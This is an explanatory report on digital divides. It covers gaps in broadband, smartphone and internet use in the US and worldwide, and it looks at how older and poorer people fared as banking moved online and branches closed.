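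The age gap in home broadband nearly closed. In January 2010, 79 percent of under-30s and 27 percent of people aged 65 and over had broadband at home. By 2026 the rates were 74 and 71 percent, partly because some young adults do without it. The education gap has narrowed since 2021, as the rate rose six points among people with a high school education or less and fell from 94 to 89 percent among college graduates. The rural gap shows little sign of closing. Rural areas were 12 points behind the suburbs in 2026, compared with 10 to 20 points in the five surveys of 2010.

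FCC figures seem to contradict all this. They show that 80.6 percent of households with incomes under $20,000 had high-speed internet service in 2024, up from 56.1 percent in 2016. Among households with incomes of $75,000 or more, the rate rose from 94.3 to 97.3 percent. By this measure, the gap more than halved, from 38 to 17 percentage points.

The two sources count different things. The FCC's figure covers every kind of internet service except dial-up, so it includes households whose only connection is a mobile data plan. Pew's broadband figure counts only home subscriptions, so it leaves out phone-only users, who go online by smartphone but have no home broadband. In 2024, phone-only users were 31 percent of adults in Pew's lowest bracket. Adding them to the 57 percent with broadband gives 88 percent, a little above the FCC's figure for a poorer group of households. The same sum for the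 top bracket gives 98 percent, close to the FCC's 97.3. So both series are right, and nearly all of the narrowing the FCC recorded came from connections that Pew does not count as home broadband.

### The rest of the world

Worldwide, 76 percent of people use the internet, about 6.3 billion, while 2 billion remain offline. These estimates come from ITU (2026), whose press release of 3 November has the latest figures:

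| Share using the internet in 2026 | |
|---|---|
| High-income countries | 93% |
| Low-income countries | 32% |
| Urban residents | 82% |
| Rural residents | 63% |
| People aged 15 to 24 | 86% |
| Everyone else | 74% |
| Men | 79% |
| Women | 74% |

The gap between rich and poor countries is by far the largest of these. At 61 percentage points, or 3.3 in log-odds, it is wider than the gaps between old and young Americans or between rich and poor Americans were in 2000. Internet use in low-income countries is now 32 percent, about the same as the 34 percent in the poorest American households in 2000.

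The urban-rural gap in internet use is widest in countries where few people are online. In 2025, city dwellers in high-income countries were 1.1 times as likely as rural people to use the internet, compared with 2.6 times in Africa, according to ITU's *The urban-rural divide remains wide in regions with low penetration* (2025). In low-income countries, 14 percent of rural people were online, a little over a third of the urban share.

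Trends in internet use are only safe to read within one edition of ITU's yearly report, because ITU revises its estimates for earlier years whenever better data arrive, and the World Bank, whose income groups ITU uses, also moves countries between groups. The 2025 edition put low-income countries at 23 percent, so comparing it with the 2026 edition would make them appear to have gained nine points in a single year. Rural use was 48 percent in ITU's *Little progress in bridging the urban-rural divide* (2024), 58 percent in the 2025 edition and 63 percent in 2026. Urban use appears to have fallen from 85 to 82 percent between the last two editions, although it did not really fall. The trend in the gap also differs between editions. In the 2024 edition, the urban rate stayed at 1.7 times the rural one for four years, while in the 2025 edition the ratio fell from 1.6 to 1.5 over four years.

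Lack of a signal explains little of the remaining gap in internet use. About 97 percent of the world's people live within reach of at least a 3G mobile network, so those without one can make up no more than about an eighth of the people offline. According to ITU (2025), people most often say they stay offline because they don't need the internet, lack the skills to use it, or find it too expensive. Price is a serious obstacle in the least developed countries, where the median cost of a basic mobile data plan is 6.1 percent of national income per person, compared with 1.2 percent worldwide and a target of 2 percent.

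Internet use also differs within countries. Nearly everyone with a university education is online, and in some countries the share of people online is more than 60 percentage points higher among the most educated than among the least educated. In Europe and the former Soviet states, where most people use the internet, the age gap has almost closed and the urban-rural gap is below ten percentage points.

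### Skill and use among people already online

Gaps in use are much wider than gaps in access. McClain and Bishop report that in 2025, 63 percent of Americans under 30 said they were online almost constantly, compared with 14 percent of those 65 and over. The share was 50 percent in households with incomes of $100,000 or more and 34 percent in those under $30,000. The shares are similar among internet users alone, at about 64 and 16 percent by age and 51 and 37 percent by income.

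Time online is a crude measure, since a person can spend all day on the internet without being good at finding things there. In a study published in 2002, Hargittai measured skill directly by asking 54 internet users from one New Jersey county to find various kinds of information online and recording whether they succeeded and how long they took. Their results varied widely. Younger people and those with more internet experience did better, while men and women differed little.

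Skill gaps seem unlikely to disappear as today's young people grow older, although that study might suggest they will. Hargittai later studied American first-year university students, who were all young and online. Those with more educated parents knew more about the web and used it for a wider range of things.

In a study published in 2011, van Dijk and his colleague Alexander van Deursen also gave 109 Dutch adults tasks to perform. They measured the ability to use a browser and navigate websites separately from the ability to judge and use information. Most participants did well on the basic operations but much worse at handling information. Older people had more trouble with the basic operations, but age made no significant difference to the harder skills. Education mattered for both. If that holds generally, teaching pensioners to use a browser will close the age gap in basic skills but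 leave the educational gap open.

A few years later the same researchers found that Dutch people with little education spent more of their free time online than highly educated people did. They spent more of it on games and chatting, and less on activities likely to help them in work or study. The gap in hours had reversed, so anyone judging only by time online would have placed the disadvantaged group ahead. In the American figures, near-constant use is still more common among people with higher incomes, perhaps because those figures include time online at work.

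The Dutch results partly support van Dijk and Hacker's forecast of growing gaps in skill and use, since large differences remained in a country where almost everyone was online. They do not show that the differences grew, because the tests changed between studies and there is no data series for skill like the one for access. Worldwide evidence is even thinner, and ITU has skills data for only a limited number of countries. In those countries, internet users are most likely to have online communication and collaboration skills, while basic skills overall vary widely between countries.

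## Did mobile phones and smartphones close the gap in access?

Mobile phones gave telephone access to many people who had never had a landline, and smartphones later spread through the United States about twice as fast as the internet had. Together they closed most of the gap in phone ownership. They did less to close the gap in internet access, and people who go online only by phone can do less than people with a computer and home broadband.

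### Skipping the landline

A landline company has to run a wire to every home it serves, and the revenue from a remote home may never cover the cost. A mobile tower serves everyone within range who has a handset. Mobile customers can also pay in advance, in small amounts, which avoids the kind of regular bill that many American farm families stopped paying in the 1920s and 1930s. Countries with few landlines could therefore go straight to mobile phones, which development researchers call leapfrogging.

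In seven sub-Saharan African countries that Pew Research Center surveyed in 2014, a median of only 2 percent of people had a working landline at home, but 89 percent of Nigerians and 83 percent of Ghanaians owned a mobile phone. Only 8 percent of Ghanaians had owned one in 2002. American ownership rose from 62 percent in 2002 to about 90 percent in 2014, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans’ Use of Mobile Devices in 2026* (2026). Ghana's gap with the United States therefore shrank from 54 percentage points to about 7, and from 2.9 to 0.6 in log-odds. By contrast, the gap in internet use between poor and old Americans and other Americans narrowed little in log-odds.

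Most of these were basic phones for calls, text messages and, in some countries, mobile money. Mobile internet has spread much more slowly. The GSMA, the association of mobile network operators, divides the people who do not use it into two groups in *The State of Mobile Internet Connectivity 2025* (2025). The coverage gap is the share of people who live out of reach of a mobile broadband signal, and the usage gap is the share who live within reach of one but are not online.

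TelecomLead's *Africa Mobile Internet Usage Gap Widens* reports the GSMA's estimates of Africa's coverage gap in both years, its usage gap in 2024 and the change in its usage gap. The other figures here are calculated from those.

| Share of Africans | 2015 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| No mobile broadband signal (coverage gap) | 41% | 9% |
| Signal, but no use of mobile internet (usage gap) | about 45% | 64% |
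| Use mobile internet | about 14% | 27% |

Over nine years, the share of Africans covered by mobile networks rose by 32 percentage points, but the share using mobile internet rose by only about 13. Two years later, little had changed. GSMA's *Africa’s Digital Progress Accelerates, but 64% Usage Gap Shows Next Challenge*, published in November 2026, put coverage at 92 percent and use at 28 percent. Low smartphone ownership seems to have limited use. In 2024, only 24 percent of Africans owned a smartphone, compared with 56 percent of people worldwide.

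### A signal, but no use

According to the GSMA, 4.8 billion people, about 59 percent of the world, used mobile internet on their own device at the end of 2025. Another 3.1 billion lived within reach of a signal but did not use mobile internet, about ten times the roughly 300 million who had no signal. The number of users grew by 160 million in 2025, down from 190 million in 2024.

The GSMA's total of 3.4 billion non-users is far higher than ITU's estimate of 2.2 billion people offline in 2025, partly because the GSMA counts people as users only if they use mobile internet on their own device. Someone who goes online only on a borrowed phone or shared computer is therefore a non-user.

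The GSMA's total also seems to include children. GSMA's *810 million women still not using mobile internet* (2026) counts 810 million women and 595 million men in low- and middle-income countries who do not use mobile internet. These must be adults, because the 595 million are 26 percent of men, which implies only 2.3 billion men. Most of the remaining 2 billion or so non-users in the total are probably under 18, since few adults in rich countries are offline. The usage gap among adults is therefore much smaller than the headline figure, especially in Africa, which has the youngest population of any continent.

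Adults in low- and middle-income countries most often cite the price of a handset as a barrier to access, followed by a lack of digital skills. Other barriers include poor literacy, worries about safety, and too little relevant content. At the end of 2025, a basic internet-enabled phone cost the poorest fifth of people in these countries 44 percent of an average month's income, and 76 percent in sub-Saharan Africa. Spread over two years, the 44 percent would come to less than 2 percent of income, so part of the difficulty is having to pay all at once.

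The GSMA has an interest in this ranking, since its members sell data plans and other companies make the handsets. Price is less prominent in ITU's surveys, where many respondents say they do not need the internet. But other evidence suggests that handsets matter. Most people in the usage gap do not own an internet-enabled phone, and most people who do own one, particularly a smartphone, use mobile internet. That doesn't prove that a free phone would bring the rest online, because people who want the internet are the most likely to buy a smartphone.

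In low- and middle-income countries, 65 percent of women and 74 percent of men use mobile internet, according to TelecomLead's *1.5 bn Women Use Mobile Internet, But 810 mn Remain Offline*. Women are therefore 12 percent less likely than men to use it, a gap of nine percentage points, or 0.4 in log-odds. The gap has narrowed slowly since 2022. More than two thirds of offline women live in sub-Saharan Africa and South Asia. The gap between rural and urban areas is larger. Devex's *Why are 3.4 billion people still offline?* reports that rural adults are 25 percent less likely than urban adults to use mobile internet.

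Handsets are becoming more expensive, partly because data centres for AI are competing for the same memory chips. According to the GSMA, memory cost more than twice as much in early 2026 as in the third quarter of 2025, then rose by another 80 to 90 percent in the second quarter of 2026, to at least three and a half times the starting price. The GSMA had calculated that almost 1.6 billion people could afford a $30 smartphone and about 2.2 billion a $20 one, but it now considers neither price achievable. The Standard's *AI driven chip shortage slowing efforts to get world online* reports that the GSMA's director general, Vivek Badrinath, told AFP that many manufacturers had cut back on cheap phones. Phones wear out, so if prices stay high, some people who are online now may not be able to replace theirs. American farms gave up their telephones when the service no longer seemed worth its cost,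 and mobile internet use could fall in a similar way.

### Smartphones in the United States

When Pew first measured smartphone ownership, in May 2011, 35 percent of American adults had a smartphone (Smith, 2011, *35% of American adults own a smartphone*). Its surveys have since put the figure at 91 percent.

| Share who own a smartphone | 2011 | 2021 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 35% | 85% | 91% |
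| Aged 18 to 29 | 52% | 96% | 97% |
| Aged 30 to 49 | 45% | 95% | 97% |
| Aged 50 to 64 | 24% | 83% | 91% |
| Aged 65 and over | 11% | 61% | 79% |
| Household income under $30,000 | 22% | 76% | 80% |
| Top income bracket | 59% | nearly all | 98% |

The top income bracket started at $75,000 in 2011 and at $100,000 in the later surveys. The 2011 figures are rough, because 14 percent of mobile phone owners that year did not know whether their phone was a smartphone. Pew also counted as smartphone owners anyone who said their phone ran a smartphone system such as Android.

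Smartphone ownership rose from 51 to 85 percent of adults in eight years, from 2013 to 2021. Internet use took about fifteen years to rise from 52 percent in 2000 to 86 percent in 2015. Pew did all of these surveys by telephone, so its later change of method does not affect the comparison.

Older people also caught up in about half the time they had taken with the internet. In 2019, 53 percent of people aged 65 and over had a smartphone, as 9to5Mac, a technology news site, reported from Pew's figures, eight years after people under 30 had reached 52 percent. The lag was longer at higher rates. Under-30s passed 70 percent in late 2012 or early 2013, and people aged 65 and over did so sometime between 2021 and 2025, about ten years later. The same lag for the internet was 19 years. Some 80 percent of people aged 18 to 34 had a smartphone by 2013, according to the news report *56% of US adults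 have smartphones* (2013), and people aged 65 and over were at 79 percent in 2026.

In 2011, 59 percent of households in the top income bracket had a smartphone. Poor households reached that rate within eight years, since infoDOCKET's *Digital Divide Persists Even As Lower-Income Americans Make Gains in Tech Adoption* (2019) shows that 71 percent of them had one by 2019. The lag was probably closer to six years. Smartphone ownership among poor households has grown slowly since 2019, rising five percentage points by 2021 and four more in the next five years.

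A technology that spreads twice as fast as another, with half the lag between groups, should be just as unequally spread at each stage of adoption. The age gap in smartphone ownership fits that rule. In 2013, when 56 percent of adults had a smartphone, the rate was 18 percent among people aged 65 and over (Smith, 2013, *Smartphone Ownership 2013*) and about 80 percent among those aged 18 to 34. In 2000, when 52 percent of adults used the internet, the rates for the oldest and youngest were 14 and 70 percent. In log-odds, the age gap in smartphone ownership was 2.2 in 2011, 2.7 in 2021 and 2.2 in 2026, about as wide as the gap in internet use.

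The income gap in smartphone ownership fell from 37 to 18 percentage points but grew in log-odds from 1.6 to about 2.5. Pew does not adjust its income brackets for inflation, which accounts for some of that growth. Even so, 20 percent of people in the lowest bracket have no smartphone, while 9 percent do not use the internet. National ownership has stayed at 91 percent since 2024, so the normalisation model, in which every group reaches the same ceiling, may not hold for smartphones.

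Most people without a smartphone have a simpler mobile phone. Fourteen percent of people aged 65 and over own one, as do 12 percent of people in the lowest income bracket. Nearly everyone now has some kind of mobile phone, including 96 percent of the oldest group and 94 percent of the poorest.

Age and income gaps in smartphone ownership reinforce each other. In 2011, among people with household incomes below $30,000, 39 percent of those under 30 had a smartphone, which was above the national average, compared with 4 percent of those aged 65 and over. Anderson and Perrin (2017), in *Tech Adoption Climbs Among Older Adults*, found that by late 2016, 81 percent of older people with incomes of $75,000 or more had a smartphone, compared with 27 percent of those with less than $30,000. The national rate was 77 percent. Lack of confidence also mattered, since about three quarters of older people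 said they usually needed someone else to set up a new device or show them how to use it.

Some groups that were behind in adopting the internet were ahead in adopting smartphones. In 2011, 44 percent of Black and Hispanic adults had a smartphone, compared with 30 percent of white adults. By 2026, the rates were 88 percent for Black adults, 92 percent for Hispanic adults and 91 percent for white adults. Rural residents started 17 percentage points behind suburban residents and are now five points behind.

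### Phone-only users

Phone-only users, who have a smartphone but no home broadband, were 8 percent of American adults in 2013 and 16 percent in 2026, or more than 40 million people. The share has been 15 or 16 percent since 2021. The series also shows 20 percent in 2018, but that was probably a measurement error. Pew was changing its broadband question at the time, and home broadband appeared to fall by eight percentage points and then recover within a year.

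| Phone-only users, share of each group | 2013 | 2021 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household income under $30,000 | 12% | 27% | 29% |
| Top income bracket | 5% | 6% | 7% |
| Aged 18 to 29 | 12% | 28% | 24% |
| Aged 65 and over | 3% | 12% | 16% |
| Hispanic adults | 16% | 25% | 23% |
| Black adults | 10% | 17% | 19% |
| White adults | 6% | 12% | 13% |

In 2026, 23 percent of people with a high school education or less were phone-only users, compared with 9 percent of college graduates. The share was 20 percent of adults in both cities and rural areas, but 11 percent in the suburbs.

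About a quarter of adults without home broadband had a smartphone in 2013, and almost three quarters had one in 2026. Smartphones therefore brought internet access to most people without home broadband. Some people may also have decided that a smartphone was enough, which would help explain why home broadband stopped spreading at around four fifths of adults.

Some phone-only users, who have a smartphone but no home broadband, go without broadband by choice. The share of college graduates who are phone-only rose from 4 to 9 percent between 2021 and 2026, and probably few of them are unable to afford broadband. However, Pew Research Center (2015) found that about 10 percent of Americans were phone-only, and roughly seven in ten of them, or 7 percent of Americans, had no other easy way to get online.

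These people, whom Pew called "smartphone-dependent," often could not rely on their phones either. According to eWeek's *For Some Americans, Smartphones Offer Their Only Internet Access*, 48 percent had at some point needed to cancel or suspend their service because of the cost, and 30 percent often reached their data limit. The trade news site Telecompetitor reported that they were also less likely than other smartphone owners to have a bank account or health insurance.

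A small screen also makes some tasks harder. In another Pew survey from 2015, nearly half of the people who had looked for work on a smartphone had trouble with job pages not displaying properly, and more than a third had trouble typing long answers or sending documents. *Digital divide persists even as Americans with lower incomes make gains* (Vogels, 2021) reports that lower-income smartphone owners were especially likely to look for and apply for jobs by phone. In April 2020, when schools had closed, 59 percent of lower-income parents whose children had remote lessons expected at least one of three obstacles: unreliable internet, no computer, or schoolwork that had to be done on a phone.

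The same pattern appears outside the United States. Correa, Pavez and Contreras (2020), in *Digital inclusion through mobile phones?*, compared Chileans who went online only by phone with those who also used a computer. The phone-only group had weaker internet skills and did fewer kinds of things online. It is hard to tell how much of that comes from the phone, because people who rely on one also tend to have less money and less schooling, and both affect what people do online.

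People in poorer countries usually go online by phone. Mobile connections made up 84 percent of all broadband connections in low- and middle-income countries in 2024. The share of people there who rely on a phone is probably lower, since a whole family can use one fixed line, but it must be far above the 16 percent in the United States.

### What a cheap device leaves open

Vogels's figures for 2021 show that the income gap in access varies with the equipment counted. Among Americans with household incomes under $30,000, 24 percent had no smartphone, 41 percent had no computer and 43 percent had no home broadband, while nearly everyone with $100,000 or more had all three. Only 23 percent of the poorer group had a smartphone, a computer, a tablet and broadband together, compared with 63 percent of the richer group. Smartphones, the cheapest way to get online, had spread furthest, but the equipment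 that makes long documents and forms manageable was still shared much less equally.

AI assistants run on phones, so people whose only device is a phone can use them without buying another. Adoption rates will therefore be a poor measure of what equipment people have. They will count someone who types questions into a prepaid phone the same as someone who has an assistant work through a folder of documents on a laptop.

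## What happened to people who did not take up online banking?

Most people in Europe and the United States now bank online or by phone app, and banks have closed many of their branches, so customers who kept using branches have lost much of their service. Some travel further, some leave banking tasks undone, and some have a relative do their banking. The spread of the telephone, by contrast, mostly did not make non-users worse off, since a family without one could still write letters and visit shops.

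### Who banks online?

Eurostat counts people aged 16 to 74 as online banking users if they checked an account or made payments online in the previous three months (DBnomics, *Individuals using the internet for internet banking*, 2025). In the EU, their share doubled from 34 percent in 2010 to about 70 percent in 2025 (Trading Economics, *Individuals using the internet for internet banking*, 2026). The log-odds rose by 0.10 a year, close to the pace of telephone adoption in the United States between 1940 and 1970.

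Americans took up mobile banking faster. In the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation's household surveys, 23.2 percent of households used it in 2013 and 74.9 percent in 2023 (Adams and Sherlund, *Where's The Bank?*, 2025). The log-odds of use rose by 0.23 a year, about as fast as for smartphones. In Britain, 75 percent of people with a day-to-day account used a banking app in the year to 2024 (HM Treasury, *Government commits to safeguard face-to-face banking*, 2026).

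The gaps between groups below come from Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus sees sharp rise in online banking* (2025), osna.fm's *German Online Banking Surges to Record High*, and Age UK's *Digital Done Right* (2026). Cyprus Mail reports Eurostat's figures, and Age UK, a charity for older people, used a large English study of ageing.

| Groups compared | Year | First group | Second group | Point gap | Ratio gap |
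|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU internet users aged 25–64 and 65–74 | 2024 | 76% | 59% | 17 | 1.3 |
| Germans aged 16–24 and 65–74 | 2014 | 35% | 23% | 12 | 1.5 |
| Germans aged 16–24 and 65–74 | 2024 | 64% | 44% | 20 | 1.5 |
| English people aged 65–74 and 85 and over | 2023–24 | 72% | 31% | 41 | 2.3 |
| Internet users in Denmark and Romania | 2024 | 98% | 17% | 81 | 5.8 |

Across the EU, 66 percent of internet users aged 16 to 24 use online banking, ten points lower than the share among those aged 25 to 64, probably because many of them have little money to manage. In Germany, people aged 25 to 34 had the highest rate in both years, but it rose by only six points over the decade. The rate among those aged 65 to 74 rose by 21 points, so their gap with the 25 to 34 group narrowed by 15 points, but they fell further behind teenagers and students.

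The gap between countries is much wider than any gap by age. Lack of internet access cannot explain it, because the Danish and Romanian figures cover only people who were already online. National income doesn't fully explain it either, since Latvia, one of the EU's poorer members, is at 91 percent.

Eurostat's survey also leaves out people over 74, who use online banking least. In England, 51 percent of people aged 75 to 84 bank online, compared with 31 percent of those aged 85 and over. Including people over 74 would lower the EU average and widen the age gap.

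Income, education and social grade matter too. *Bank Competition Amid Digital Disruption* (Jiang, Yu and Zhang, 2022) found that younger, richer and better-educated Americans led the move from branches to digital banking. Age UK's *The impact of the rise of online banking on older people* (2023) reports that, among older people in Britain, the older members of professional, managerial and clerical households were more comfortable with online banking than the younger members of working-class households.

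Underbanked American households, which have a bank account but also use services such as payday lenders and pawnshops, were an exception to this pattern. In 2013, 29.2 percent of them used mobile banking, compared with 21.7 percent of fully banked households, according to Banking Exchange's *Mobile devices give underbanked financial foothold*. For some underbanked households, banking by phone was probably easier than going to a branch.

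### The branches close

About 15,000 British bank branches have closed since the 1980s, according to the Access to Banking Services Review, an independent inquiry for the Treasury that Richard Lloyd chaired and that reported in November 2026. The consumer group Which?, whose count Age UK uses, found that 6,871 branches, 69 percent of those open in January 2015, had since closed. Scottish Financial News' *Treasury launches independent banking review with October deadline for branch closure probe* gives a slightly lower count, 6,719.

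The share of the British population living within three miles of a branch of one of the larger banks or building societies fell from 87 percent in 2022 to 79.6 percent in 2025. The number of people living further away grew by roughly five million, or more than half. Coverage was much patchier in rural areas than in towns.

The number of bank branches in the United States fell 19 percent between 2014 and 2024, from 94,725 to 76,742, but the average distance to the nearest branch rose by only 0.02 to 0.28 miles, depending on how densely people lived. Adams and Sherlund measured the distance from every inhabited census block, the smallest area for which the Census Bureau publishes data. Poorer areas and those with more minority residents had somewhat different access from others, but the differences did not widen much.

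The likely reason is that American banks mostly closed branches that had others nearby. Adams and Sherlund cite a study of closures from 2013 to 2018 in which the median distance from a closed branch to one still open was 0.18 miles in urban areas and 0.64 miles in rural ones. Even so, about 12 million Americans (3.8 percent) lived in "banking deserts" in 2023, which are areas with no branch within two miles in cities, five in suburbs or ten in rural areas.

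Researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago found that when a branch is 10 percent further away, people visit it about 14 percent less often. If the same relationship holds over longer distances, a branch twice as far away gets around 60 percent fewer visits. These averages don't show the effect on people for whom an extra mile is hardest, such as those who cannot drive.

### Who lost when the branches closed?

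That online banking caused branches to close is hard to show, because both followed the financial crisis and other changes in the economy. Jiang, Yu and Zhang used the spread of 3G, the first mobile network fast enough for practical phone banking, which reached some American counties years before others. They compared the change in branch numbers in counties that gained coverage with the change in counties that did not yet have it.

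Richer and faster-growing counties might have got 3G first and seen different banking trends anyway. To address this, the researchers also predicted 3G coverage from how often lightning strikes an area. Lightning makes networks expensive to maintain and slows their construction, but it should not otherwise affect what banks do. The results held when the researchers used this predicted coverage.

Once 3G covered a whole county, the number of bank branches fell by 1.4 percent. More than twice as many closed in counties with younger populations as in older ones. The number of banks serving an area rose by 2.7 percent, because some could now reach customers without a branch. These banks competed on price. The banks that relied most on branches kept more of them open, but paid less on deposits and charged more for loans. Customers who wanted a branch therefore had fewer to choose from and paid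 more. As UCLA Anderson Review points out, an older person in a young county is especially exposed, because whether the branch stays open depends on the neighbours' habits.

Survey data showed the same pattern. After 3G arrived, people under 45 were 24.9 percent less likely to be unbanked (to have no account) or underbanked, and people over 45 were 12.6 percent more likely. Both effects were strongest among families with incomes below $30,000. Jiang and colleagues used a model of the banking market to estimate that young savers gained the equivalent of about one cent for every dollar deposited, while older savers lost seven cents.

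These losses were real but small. Between 2014 and 2024, 19 percent of branches closed, so the 1.4 percent fall attributed to 3G explains only a little of the total. The estimated rise in the share of older households with no account was just 0.15 percentage points. Nationally, the share of households with no account fell from 8.2 percent in 2011 to 4.2 percent in 2023, and the FDIC links about two thirds of that fall to better household circumstances, particularly higher incomes and more education.

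Few older Americans have dropped out of banking. The Federal Reserve's *Economic Well-Being of U.S. Households in 2025* (2026) reports that 2 percent of people aged 60 and over have no bank account, compared with 12 percent of those under 30. The share is 21 percent among people with incomes under $25,000 and 1 percent among those with $100,000 or more. As with the telephone, older people are the most likely to have the basic service. Branch closures have made that service worse for them, but these figures don't measure its quality.

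Jiang and colleagues first proposed a cap on branch closures, which raised prices in their model but left customers better off overall. In the final version, *Bank competition amid digital disruption* (2026), they instead argue for subsidising older savers to bank online. The abstract still reports a loss to older savers but no longer mentions the rise in people without bank accounts, so the loss is the safer finding.

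### Getting by without online banking

More than three million British adults regularly rely on banking in person, or more than four million including occasional users, according to evidence given to the Lloyd inquiry. Some estimates in the same evidence suggest that around 40 percent of consumers have been unable to reach a local in-person service after closures. Nearly one in five of those could not do the banking they needed, which would be about 8 percent of all consumers. The inquiry described these figures as hard to pin down, partly because help from friends and family hides the need.

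Many people help others with their banking. *Hidden Heroes*, a study for LINK, which runs Britain's cash machine network, found that almost 20 percent of adults help someone with basic money tasks, most often a parent. A Lloyds Bank survey in 2024 found that 11 million people help others with digital banking. According to Age UK, relatives and carers check balances, make payments, withdraw cash, manage passwords and look out for fraud.

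A relative who manages someone's password can usually see and move all their money. Most helpers are presumably honest, but Age UK warns that people without a trusted relative may have to depend on someone they do not know well. Others have nobody to help them. Arvind, 79, recalls that when he said he had no computer, officials suggested he ask a neighbour. Age UK's *Access to Banking Services Review* (2026), submitted as evidence to the inquiry, quotes a person whose mother wanted to move her savings into her current account after her branch closed. The mother rarely left the house, was hard of hearing, avoided the telephone and had never used the internet.

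In Age UK's 2022 polling, depositing cash was by some distance the service older people most wanted in person, and the charity says people on low incomes of all ages use in-person services to budget. British law protects access to cash but not yet to other banking services. Banks have set up shared premises called banking hubs, run by Cash Access UK, a company they fund. It lists 237 hubs, about one for every 28 branches closed since 2015. In 2024, 17 percent of British adults said it was difficult to get to a bank, building society or credit union by their usual transport.

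In 2025, 5 percent of American account holders aged 60 and over had paid an overdraft fee in the past year, compared with 15 percent of those under 30. There is no sign in these figures that lacking online banking, and so being unable to check a balance at any hour, leads older people to pay more in overdraft fees. The higher prices at branch-reliant banks are better evidence that staying with a branch costs money.

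Fear of fraud is one reason people stay offline. Three quarters of people over 50 worry about scams sometimes or often, according to Age UK, and Evelyn, 71, says she feels "vulnerable to making mistakes and being scammed." People who avoid online banking escape one danger but face another if they share a password with a helper. The Lloyd inquiry listed risk-taking, financial costs, stress and lost time among the harms of losing in-person services.

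The inquiry recommended that the law require large banks to provide reasonable access to in-person services. The government accepted this on the day of publication but has yet to decide what counts as reasonable. Age UK wants key services within three miles of 95 percent of people in the countryside and within one mile in towns, far beyond present coverage. The inquiry acknowledged that bank customers ultimately pay for branches, and said that better digital and telephone banking could reduce the number of people who need them.

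### Doctors, car parks and landlines

Other services have followed banks online. Age UK found that 47 percent of people aged 65 and over in England manage their healthcare online, for example by booking appointments. The rate falls from 55 percent among those aged 65 to 74 to 41 percent at 75 to 84 and 24 percent at 85 and over. In each age group, fewer people manage their healthcare online than bank online, yet some surgeries have stopped taking bookings by phone. Garth, 79, says his surgery told him it was no longer allowed to take them. England's health safety investigators have warned that patients who struggle with digital services may miss appointments or get care late.

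App-only parking deters even some people who are comfortable online. Andrew, 82, banks online, uses the health service's app and attends webinars, but says he would look elsewhere if a car park required him to download an app. Another person told Age UK that they rang for a Blue Badge, the British parking permit for disabled people, and were sent to a website with no phone number.

Telephone companies are also replacing Britain's copper landlines with calls over the internet, and they plan to finish by the end of January 2027. In July 2025, 3.2 million customers had not switched, almost one in five households with a landline. Two people who relied on alarm pendants connected to their telephones died in 2023 in cases that Age UK links to the change. Engineers later found a way to move customers over without their having to do anything. This method will last only five years, but it does more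 than an app could for people who are ill or do not answer letters.

### Why adoption rates hide reluctant and assisted users

An online banking user may be glad to use it, may use it because the branch has closed, or may have someone else do it for them. Age UK's report shows how differently older people relate to the internet. It sorts people aged 65 and over in England into four groups:

| Group | Share | Bank online | How much help they get |
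|---|---|---|---|
| Digitally included | 15% | 100% | Rarely or never |
| Partially included | 47% | 82% | 63% rarely or never |
| Partially excluded | 25% | 31% | 66% some or all of the time |
| Excluded | 13% | None | Never go online |

Some people in the partially included group get help "rarely or never". If the rest get it at least sometimes, then about a third of all older people, or nearly two fifths of older internet users, go online with help. In an adoption rate, they count the same as Trevor, an 85-year-old engineer who keeps his household accounts in a spreadsheet.

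Many people who bank online still want a branch for some things. Age UK's 2022 survey found that 75 percent of older people in Britain wanted to do at least one banking task in person, and its later data show that 61 percent of older people in England bank online. Even if everyone who does not bank online wants some service in person, at least 36 percent of older people do both. Setting up access for a carer or dealing with a death in the family is harder to do online than checking a balance. The same is true in the United States, where 67.9 percent of households used a bank teller in 2023 but only 3.6 percent relied entirely on one.

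Reluctance is harder to count, because people who bank online unwillingly give the same survey answer as those who like it. In the 2022 survey, 31 percent of older people said they were uncomfortable with the idea of banking online. Age UK's *Offline and Overlooked* names lack of interest as a primary reason for staying off the internet. But among people in the English study who never go online, 49 percent said their skills were not good enough, 30 percent said they did not trust the internet, and only 24 percent saw no reason to use it. Choice explains some non-use, but lack of ability or trust appears to explain more.

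People who bank through someone else may be counted as either users or non-users of online banking. Cynthia, 90, has never been online, and her nephew does her online banking. A survey of internet use will count her as a non-user, while her bank's records show an account that someone logs in to. If the bank uses those records to judge whether customers still need a branch, she looks like a satisfied online customer. People who borrowed telephones in the 1990s were similarly hard to classify, but borrowing a neighbour's telephone did not give the neighbour control of the borrower's savings.

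In July 2026 Age UK said that 30 percent of older people in England had not managed their finances online in the last three months, but its September report implies 39 percent. The July figure is probably lower because it leaves out the 13 percent who never go online. Of every 87 older people who do go online, 61 bank online, so about 70 percent of that group bank online and 30 percent do not.

### Mobile money

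In poorer countries, digital finance often reached people whom banks had never served. Jiang and colleagues cite five studies from developing countries that found benefits, and describe their own study as the first evidence that digital finance can harm customers who are less comfortable with technology.

Mobile money is the best-known example. A customer gives cash to an agent, often a local shopkeeper, who credits it to an account tied to the customer's phone number. The customer can then send money through a simple menu on the phone, and the recipient can collect it as cash from another agent. The service works on a basic phone and requires neither an internet connection nor a bank account. M-Pesa, which the mobile operator Safaricom launched in Kenya in 2007, spread quickly.

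The World Bank's Global Findex, a survey of adults in more than 120 economies, found that the share of adults in sub-Saharan Africa with any kind of financial account rose from 23 percent in 2011 to 55 percent in 2021. In 2021, 33 percent had a mobile money account, compared with 10 percent worldwide.

Mobile money had two advantages over online banking in Britain. Most of its customers had no bank branch to lose, and the operators added places where people could deal with a person, while British banks were closing branches. But in the 2021 survey, roughly three in ten mobile money users in sub-Saharan Africa said they could not use their account without help from a relative or an agent. Agents are paid to help, but a customer who hands over a phone and a PIN to get that help takes much the same risk as a British pensioner who shares a banking password.

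## Why do some gaps close while others last?

A gap closes when a technology keeps spreading until nearly everyone has it. In the United States this happened with the telephone and internet use, but home broadband stopped spreading at about four fifths of adults, and rich households are still much more likely to have it than poor ones. In the last three columns of the table, the first number is the widest gap on record, in percentage points, and the second is the latest.

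| | Reached 10% | Reached 50% | Reached 90% | Age gap | Income gap | Regional gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone, US homes | before 1920 | about 1945 | 1970 | 14 → 0 (older people ahead) | 13 → 3 | 46 → 5 |
| Internet, US adults | before 2000 | 2000 | 2019 | 58 → 10 | 48 → 8 | 14 → 2 |
| Home broadband, US adults | 2002 | 2007 | not yet (78% in 2026) | 52 → 3 | 54 → 35 | 20 → 12 |
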